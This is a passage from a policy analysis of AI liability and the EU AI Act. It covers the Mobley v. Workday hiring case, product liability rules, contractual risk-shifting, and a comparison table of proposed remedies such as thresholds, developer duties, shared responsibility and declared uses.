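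Liability can also reach a party that regulation or an older legal category would miss. Judge Lin put a hypothetical to Workday in which a vendor secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know, so they have not discriminated intentionally, and without agency liability it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Similar reasoning would make it hard for the employer in the inbox example to blame the agent, because an employer does not escape responsibility by handing over its hiring.

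Private claims can continue even when regulators make enforcement a lower priority. Mobley's lawsuit went ahead after the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025 and an executive order that April made disparate-impact cases a low priority for federal agencies.

### Proof

Claimants can use these advantages only if they can obtain evidence. *Mobley* shows how a division of roles between vendor and customer can make that harder. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the data from its bias tests, as Maatman and colleagues recount in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. She found that the data were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results to give legal advice. She also found that the claimants had not shown that Workday controlled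 its customers' data on applicants, although some of those customers had already told the claimants to get the data from Workday.

The judge did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce and encouraged the parties to solve the data problem together. But the ruling gives vendors a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers, which may let those best placed to find discrimination keep their findings secret.

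The Product Liability Directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely, without having to explain how the AI works.

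A court also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. The Council of the EU's text gives the example of a product that lacks logs required by law. The AI Act imposes its logging requirement on high-risk systems, so if a supplier's wording keeps an assistant out of that tier, an injured user can't rely on a breach of that requirement to have a defect presumed.

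Causation may be the greater obstacle when an output only prompts a person to act. The woman with the melanoma must show that she would have seen a doctor if the app had answered correctly. The institute also warns against inferring a defect from a single mistake, because some software errors are unavoidable and the law does not require absolute safety.

### Contracts that move the risk

A vendor that loses in court may not be the one that finally pays, because businesses use indemnities, in which one party promises to cover the other's legal losses. Chang notes that Workday negotiates indemnities with its more than 10,000 business customers, and sees this as a reason not to fear that agency liability would cripple the software industry.

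Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a contract can't limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. Companies can still agree on how to split the compensation among themselves. For example, a manufacturer that uses a small company's software as a component can agree not to seek reimbursement from that company. This protects small suppliers without reducing the victim's claim, but it gives those suppliers less reason to prevent defects.

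The opposite arrangement, in which a large model developer uses standard terms to make a small vendor pay for every claim, is more worrying because the vendor can't inspect or retrain the model. Chang's account relies on negotiation between equals, which describes Workday and a multinational employer better than a ten-person firm clicking "accept". Even a fair division of costs does not help if the party that has to pay is insolvent.

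### Small and scattered harms

Moffatt recovered a few hundred dollars because an online tribunal made the claim cheap to bring. Few passengers would have hired a lawyer for that amount. An airline whose chatbot overcharges 10,000 customers by C$50 each gains C$500,000 and may never face a claim.

Rejected applicants have a similar problem, since one failed application proves very little. Mobley could point to more than 100 rejections, all through the same vendor, and the collective action lets other applicants over forty join him. In the EU, the directive leaves room for representative actions, in which an organisation sues on behalf of many consumers. These actions can spread the cost of experts, but the product rules still exclude discrimination and purely financial loss.

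People must also suspect that something went wrong. The applicant in the inbox example received an ordinary rejection by e-mail. Unless she learns that an AI agent wrote it and that nobody read her application, she has no reason to ask for the evidence or to sue.

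## Proposed remedies and how they would work

Recruiters may share a prompt that makes a general assistant compare job applicants, even though its supplier has consistently excluded recruitment. In that case, nobody has tested the assistant for the task, it is unclear whether the employer has become a provider, and the supplier doesn't have to help. Proposals for such cases range from better guidance on the existing legal tests to abandoning the intended-purpose test. Some are older than the AI Act, and parts of them are now law.

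### Clearer thresholds

The most modest proposal leaves the Act as it is. Schnurr wants the AI Office to publish criteria for when a change to a high-risk system affects its compliance and therefore counts as a substantial modification. A change would be likely to count if it does one of the following:

- adds functions that create new or greater risks
- significantly affects how well the system performs its task
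- significantly affects its bias, robustness or interpretability

The guidance would also sort changes by where they occur (in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation's oversight) and give examples of changes that do and don't count. EU guidance on medical device software already combines such examples with a flowchart. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, includes a test of whether an update makes new attacks possible or known risks more likely or more serious.

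The vendor of product C, the shortlisting tool, could then look up most of its updates in the lists. Support for another file format would be on one list and analysis of applicants' videos on the other. The lists would be most useful for changes between these extremes, such as a new underlying model. For example, they could provide that a new model counts unless the vendor repeats its tests and the results stay within the limits of the first assessment.

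Schnurr also suggests periodic reviews of whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. Suppose product C originally shortlists 30% of applicants over fifty, and each monthly update lowers that rate by half a percentage point. No single update looks significant, but after a year the rate is 24%, a fifth lower than in the version the vendor assessed. A yearly comparison with that version would reveal the change.

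The vendor would have to keep the old test results and repeat the tests, and Schnurr accepts that regulators must weigh this burden against the benefit. If a new assessment follows, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect, under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules.

Vendors will design their updates to fit the lists. The periodic review partly solves this problem, because a vendor that splits one large change into ten small ones still has to compare the result with the original. Schnurr warns that rigid criteria may soon fall behind the technology, so he wants the guidance to stay flexible, but flexible guidance gives vendors less certainty.

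Clearer thresholds for modifications would do little about the recruiters' shared prompt, because there is no assessed version of the assistant to compare against. Schnurr therefore asks for separate guidance on when everyday use by staff brings a general system into the high-risk tier. He wants engineers and product teams, as well as lawyers, to be able to use the guidance on thresholds. HR managers would need guidance on an assistant at least as much, since they are the most likely to hear about a shared prompt.

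### Duties on those who control the use

A second approach places most duties on the company that decides what the AI is for and entitles that company to information from its suppliers. *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023) proposes placing duties mainly on the organisations that deploy and use such models, and requiring developers to cooperate with them. *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022) criticises the Commission's original proposal for assuming a linear chain in which one company places a system on the market and is responsible for it.

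Engler and Renda start from the "cheapest cost avoider", the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 term for the party that can most effectively identify and reduce a risk. They point out that with AI, there may be no single party that fits this description. A developer can know its model thoroughly without knowing what risks the model will create in a particular product. The company that uses the product can monitor it and intervene, but may not know how the model works. In the hiring example, the employer knows whether kitchen work counts as food safety experience, while only the developer knows which CVs were in the training data.

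The 2026 amendments to Article 25 moved the law in this direction by specifying what a supplier must share and adding models to the list of supplies. The remaining proposals concern who must answer requests, how much they must disclose and through which channel. Schnurr would limit the duty in Article 25(4) to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. He also suggests letting the provider request more information about inputs that do more to shape the system's risks. The vendor of product C could then request a lot of information about the model that ranks applicants but very little about the calendar service that books interviews.

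Without such limits, a supplier with thousands of customers could receive a flood of broad requests, and the legitimate ones would have to wait. Schnurr's solution is to share information according to its sensitivity:

- Suppliers would publish general facts, such as a component's functions and version.
- They would disclose test results confidentially to the customers that need them.
- They would show the most sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted third party, which would check it on the customer's behalf.

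A third party could already do this under a contract. Sending the information to a regulator instead of the customer is harder, because Article 25(4) frames the duty as owed to the high-risk provider. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* also discusses a voluntary reference repository for general-purpose models, which could spare small vendors from asking every developer the same questions.

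Documents may not be enough for a company that can reach the model only through an API. Engler and Renda argue that API access rules out many ways of examining a model and that charging by the amount of data discourages extensive testing. A small vendor that tests every new version on 50,000 CVs, for example, would pay for each run. Engler and Renda would therefore discourage API access for high-risk uses and encourage developers to hand over the model itself with full documentation. Where that doesn't happen, the developer would have to keep working with the company after the product goes on sale.

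Handing over the model would make testing much easier, but it would also expose the developer's most valuable trade secret, and many vendors lack the hardware to run a large model. Continued collaboration is the more realistic of the two suggestions because it would not require developers to share their weights, and most updates happen after the sale.

This approach can also leave the duties with a company that is poorly equipped for them. Engler and Renda give the example of a contractor that builds a bespoke system for a client. The client becomes the provider, even though it did not develop the system and may not fully understand it, so developers have a reason to sell their work as contracting. In the case of the shared prompt, the employer controls the use but may not know that there is anything to assess. A right to information would not help an employer that does not know it should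 ask.

### Duties on the model, whatever its use

The opposite approach gives the developer more duties before anyone builds a product. The AI Act already does this partly, through its documentation duties and its tier for models with systemic risk, and the Council's 2022 text would have gone further. According to Engler and Renda, supporters in Parliament and among national governments argued that the original developers would often be large technology companies with more resources and knowledge than their customers. Leaving models out of the law could also encourage developers to pass every responsibility downstream.

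In the hiring example, the developer could test whether the model gives the same CV a different rating when only the name changes. If a thousand vendors build on that model, one test could replace a thousand. Unlike rules based on intended purpose, the test would also protect applicants whose recruiters use the assistant against its supplier's instructions, because the developer would have looked for the bias before the assistant had a stated purpose.

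Critics object that a developer can't assess uses it doesn't know about. Engler and Renda think assessing every foreseeable use separately would be too burdensome and perhaps impossible. They also warn customers not to assume that a product complies because its model passed an assessment. Even if a model compares skills accurately, a product that uses it can still harm applicants by rejecting them for leaving one field blank.

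Hacker, Engel and Mauer also object that if every developer had to prepare its model for all high-risk uses, the largest companies could spread the expense over millions of customers, while smaller ones might give up. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as a Council draft of May 2022 did for firms with fewer than 250 employees and a turnover below €50 million. But a small developer's model can be as biased as a large one's, and a popular recruitment product may be built on it.

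Another problem is deciding which models need the extra duties. CERRE (2025) warns that the Act's compute threshold may soon be a poor proxy for risk because of advances in distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), fine-tuning and small specialised models. A model far below the threshold can write "lacks two of the five required skills" just as well as one far above it.

Tracing each harm to its source makes it easier to settle whether the law should regulate a model's capabilities or its uses. If a model tends to rate people with certain names lower, that defect can appear in any product that compares people. A summary may omit an applicant's welding certificate because the vendor's prompt limits it to 80 words. If nobody reads an application, the employer is responsible. Only the first of these harms is a good reason to regulate the model itself. It would be reasonable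 to require developers to test for a short list of defects that recur across uses and give the results to their customers. Requiring them to certify a model for recruitment, credit and medicine would cost far more, and each vendor would still have to test its own product.

Engler and Renda preferred "soft commitments" for developers, which Open Future's *CEPS paper on reconciling the AI value chain with the AI Act* (2022) describes as a voluntary code of conduct. The final Act instead has binding duties for model providers and a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. Engler and Renda also wanted to exempt open-source models, arguing that anybody can download and examine them. That is a good argument for lighter documentation, but a small recruitment firm may not have the skills to examine a model.

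### Classification by risk scenario or observed use

Some scholars would rely less on the provider's stated purpose for a system. Claudio Novelli and colleagues have proposed assessing concrete risk scenarios with a method adapted from climate research. The assessment covers the source of a harm, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and what can be done in response. Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued in 2023 that generative AI fits poorly into a scheme based on intended purpose, because the context and scale of its use emerge only when people start using it.

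Under either approach, a regulator assessing the recruiters' assistant would examine who uses it to compare applicants, how often, and what they do with the answers, and would give little weight to an exclusion in the supplier's terms of service. This would close the largest gap in the present rules, which is that a supplier can keep its product out of the high-risk tier by excluding a use that thousands of customers continue.

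Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much the setting can matter. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money. Results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially with better models and a second agent as chief executive. At the headquarters of *The Wall Street Journal*, the same system, with the same stated purpose, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Although the experiment involved only a vending machine, an employer has no reason to expect a recruitment agent to be less sensitive to the people who use it.

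Regulators would still have to assign a tier based on their observations, and the Act gives them no method for calculating risk. Suppose tool X has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly denying an applicant a job, and tool Y has a 1 in 10 chance of delaying an acknowledgement. If a regulator scores the severity of the lost job as 100 and of the delay as 1, multiplying probability by severity gives both tools the same risk, 0.1. If the lost job scores 1,000, tool X is ten times as risky. The result depends on the severity scores, which cannot be measured. Gasiola and colleagues find that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would begin with what the applicant stands to lose. That favours the stricter tier for tool X, although its errors are much rarer.

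They also consider the choice of method political. To prevent the "risk hacking" they warn of, regulators would have to set the method and probably the scores.

A threshold for observed use raises a similar difficulty. If 1% of an assistant's ten million business users use it to compare applicants, that is 100,000 people, yet a rule based on the share of users would probably not cover them. A rule based on the number of users would protect applicants better, but it would eventually put every popular assistant in the high-risk tier.

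The most serious drawback of classifying by observed use is that a provider has to know its duties before it sells a product, and use can be observed only afterwards. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by using stated purpose to set the tier at the time of sale and correcting it in a later review if actual use differs. The provider would then have time to enforce its exclusion of high-risk uses or meet the high-risk requirements. It would also have to find out what its customers are doing, which has drawbacks of its own.

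### Required risk management in place of categories

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, doubt that fixed barriers can work for AI. They recommend management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to identify its risks, plan how to control them and monitor the results. The company chooses the measures. They compare this to walking a dog on a leash, which lets the dog explore in many directions as long as somebody holds the other end.

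An employer with a general-purpose assistant would have to find out how its staff use it, which should turn up the shared prompt. The employer would then test, restrict or stop the comparisons, and check again later. These duties would apply whether the sentence about missing skills counted as content, a prediction or a recommendation, and whether or not anybody had "modified" the assistant's purpose.

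Article 9 of the Act already imposes a duty of this kind, but only for high-risk systems. The proposal would in effect put risk management before classification. Its cost depends on how many organisations it covers. A bakery that uses an assistant for recipes and staff rotas shouldn't need a compliance department, so lawmakers would have to decide which organisations need a full process. That would bring back categories, though they could be simpler.

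Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to relying on risk management for generative AI. According to HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*, she argues that it "cannot prevent harm arising from outcomes that cannot be known" and prefers rules for particular uses. Her point is sound for novel harms, but somebody must also foresee a particular use to write a rule for it. Some harms, such as biased comparisons of applicants, are already known. Risk management that includes regular monitoring would also catch some unexpected problems after they occur.

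A greater danger is that companies will produce the documents and change nothing. An employer could record the risk of "inconsistent candidate comparisons", list "staff awareness" as the control and leave the prompt unchanged. Only a regulator with the time and expertise to question the plan would notice. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that governing agents effectively requires deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments struggle to provide. Fixed categories are cruder, but an overworked authority can apply them more easily.

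### Shared responsibility

Data protection law offers a model for cases in which several companies contribute to one outcome. Under Article 26 of the GDPR, organisations that jointly decide why and how to process personal data are joint controllers. They must agree on who performs which duty and make the essence of that agreement available to the people whose data they process. Those people can exercise their rights against any of the controllers. Anyone harmed by the processing can claim full compensation from any controller responsible for the damage, and that controller can recover the others' shares from them. Hacker, Engel and Mauer take Article 26 as a model for cooperation between the developers and users of large generative models.

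For product C, the rule would require the model's developer, the vendor and the employer to agree in advance on who tests for bias, who keeps the logs and who answers applicants. A rejected applicant could send her questions to the employer without working out whether the prompt, the model or the recruiter was at fault. The rule goes further than a duty to share information because the companies would bear the consequences of any gaps in how they divide their responsibilities.

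Negotiating such an arrangement costs money, and large developers would probably offer standard terms that put most of the work on the vendor. The law could limit this by requiring each party to keep the tasks that only it can perform, such as explaining changes to the model.

Developers would also object to answering for decisions they can't influence. The CJEU dealt with a similar objection in a 2019 case about a shop's website with an embedded Facebook "Like" button. It held that the shop was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting and transmitting visitors' data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By analogy, a developer could share responsibility for a biased comparison but not for an employer's decision to reject everybody automatically. The limit is fair, but it brings back some of the uncertainty that joint responsibility is meant to remove, because somebody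 still has to find out which step caused the harm.

The model also works only if the companies know about each other. Schnurr describes agents that connect to outside web services only while running, so the companies behind those services may never learn that they have contributed to a high-risk use. They can hardly sign an agreement beforehand. A default rule would be needed, and the most practical one would make whoever runs the agent answer to the applicant.

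### Declared uses and restricted functions

A supplier's exclusion of recruitment would be more effective if the supplier built it into the product. Schnurr asks the AI Office to clarify what form an exclusion must take and whether technical safeguards must support it. A supplier could require API customers to declare their uses when they open an account. It would then either refuse customers that declare recruitment or give them the relevant documentation and terms. A customer that declares "drafting and translation" would get access without functions that rank people.

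Declarations of use take little effort, and they would end much of the present uncertainty about what suppliers know. They would also serve as evidence, since a vendor that declares its use as drafting and sells a CV filter could no longer claim a misunderstanding. But customers can lie or, more often, fail to update a declaration that was true when they made it. Declarations would also miss the recruiters who share the prompt, because they never opened an API account and would not think to declare anything.

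Suppliers could therefore add automatic filters, but rare uses are hard to detect. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests compare applicants, and a filter classifies 99% of all requests correctly. It catches 990 of the comparisons but wrongly flags 9,990 other requests, such as comparisons of quotations or football players, so only about one flag in eleven is correct. If a supplier blocked every flagged request, it would annoy many customers for each applicant it protected. If its staff checked the flagged requests instead, they would have to read many private documents.

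The main privacy risk comes from those documents, because CVs can reveal an applicant's health, religion or trade union membership. A supplier that reads them to enforce its own terms no longer acts only on the employer's instructions, so it probably needs its own legal basis under data protection law. Another company would also see the applicant's file, even though the review is meant to protect her.

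Monitoring can also harm competition. A supplier that sells its own recruitment product could learn from its API customers' declarations which rival products are growing and what their prompts contain. It could also refuse a competitor access and cite safety as the reason. In a comparable conflict of interest, Amazon promised the European Commission in 2022 that it would not use independent sellers' non-public data in its competing retail business.

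Several precautions would reduce these costs without removing them:

- The supplier could look at patterns, such as thousands of similar files with one repeated instruction, before it opens any document.
- The filter could run on the customer's side and report only a category of use.
- An independent body could check suspicious accounts, much like the trusted third party in Schnurr's proposal for sharing sensitive information.
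- The law could bar the supplier's product teams from using the data.

Restricting functions raises fewer privacy problems than monitoring because nobody has to read the requests, but it suits narrow products better than assistants with an open text box.

### Proposals for agents

Several 2026 proposals adapt these ideas to agents, whose purposes can emerge from the steps they choose. Nannini and colleagues base twelve steps for complying with current law on their inventory of an agent's actions and the people they affect. In their table, a finance agent that only processes invoices mainly raises data protection questions. It becomes high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness, and MiFID II applies if it gives investment advice.

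For the agent that cleared an office manager's inbox, the inventory would include "reads incoming applications" and "sends replies to strangers". The supplier could then remove the permission to reply to applicants or accept that recruitment is among the agent's uses. It is better to make that choice before an incident. But an agent that can write its own code or call new services has no complete list of possible actions, so the inventory is reliable only if software outside the model blocks every unlisted action, which would make the agent safer but noticeably less useful.

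Gardhouse and colleagues, who doubt that disclosure duties are enough, also argue that occasional inspections give regulators too few means to oversee agents and intervene, and they consider a change of course urgent. Continuous oversight would suit the agent in the inbox, which can reject an applicant in seconds, but an authority would need access to logs from very many workplaces. The objections to suppliers reading CVs also apply to public authorities reading them.

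Hacker and Holweg propose supervising the software that coordinates several agents, which would need fewer points of access. CERRE points to cloud services and model platforms, which host many models but which the Act barely takes into account. It believes they could play a key role in monitoring risks and passing on information, as part of what it calls "value-chain neutrality". A platform could notify every customer when a model changes, which would have helped the hospital whose ward alarm depended on another vendor's risk score. The drawback is that a few platforms would gain even more knowledge of, and power over, the companies that depend on them.

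Schnurr would start with guidance on how Article 25 applies when an agent enters a high-risk field by itself. That is the quickest step, but guidance can't make anyone a provider if the Act doesn't. If the supplier has excluded recruitment and the employer has given only a general instruction, the legislators would have to decide who is responsible.

### Which remedies fit together

Many of the proposals can be combined. Information rights work better if developers have already tested their models for common defects, and if customers declare their uses, a supplier knows which of them need the test results. Other proposals conflict. A supplier can't share responsibility for a use and also escape it by excluding that use. Classification by observed use depends on monitoring, so every limit on monitoring weakens it. With a fixed list, a vendor can treat certain changes as safe, but under management-based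 regulation it is expected to keep looking for risks even in those changes.

| Remedy | Failures it addresses | Failures it leaves | Remedies it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer thresholds and periodic review | Uncertainty about updates; small changes that add up | Assistants that nobody has assessed; effects on connected systems | Required risk management, if the lists become a safe harbour |
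| Duties on those who control the use, with information rights | New providers that can't get information | Uses that nobody chose; companies that don't know they have duties | Broad duties on the model, because both assign the same work |
| Duties on the model | Defects that recur in many products, including under excluded uses | Harm caused by prompts, settings or careless review | Duties on those who control the use, unless model duties stay narrow |
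| Classification by scenario or observed use | Exclusions that customers ignore; gradual changes of use | Uncertainty before the first sale | Fixed lists; strict privacy limits on monitoring |
| Required risk management | Disputes over categories; new uses by staff | Companies that only produce documents | Fixed lists |
| Shared responsibility | Gaps between companies; applicants who don't know whom to ask | Harm that nobody notices; services an agent finds while running | Exclusions that release the supplier |
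| Declared uses and restricted functions | Exclusions that exist only on paper; unplanned steps by agents | False or outdated declarations; open text boxes | Shared responsibility, if a declaration releases the supplier |
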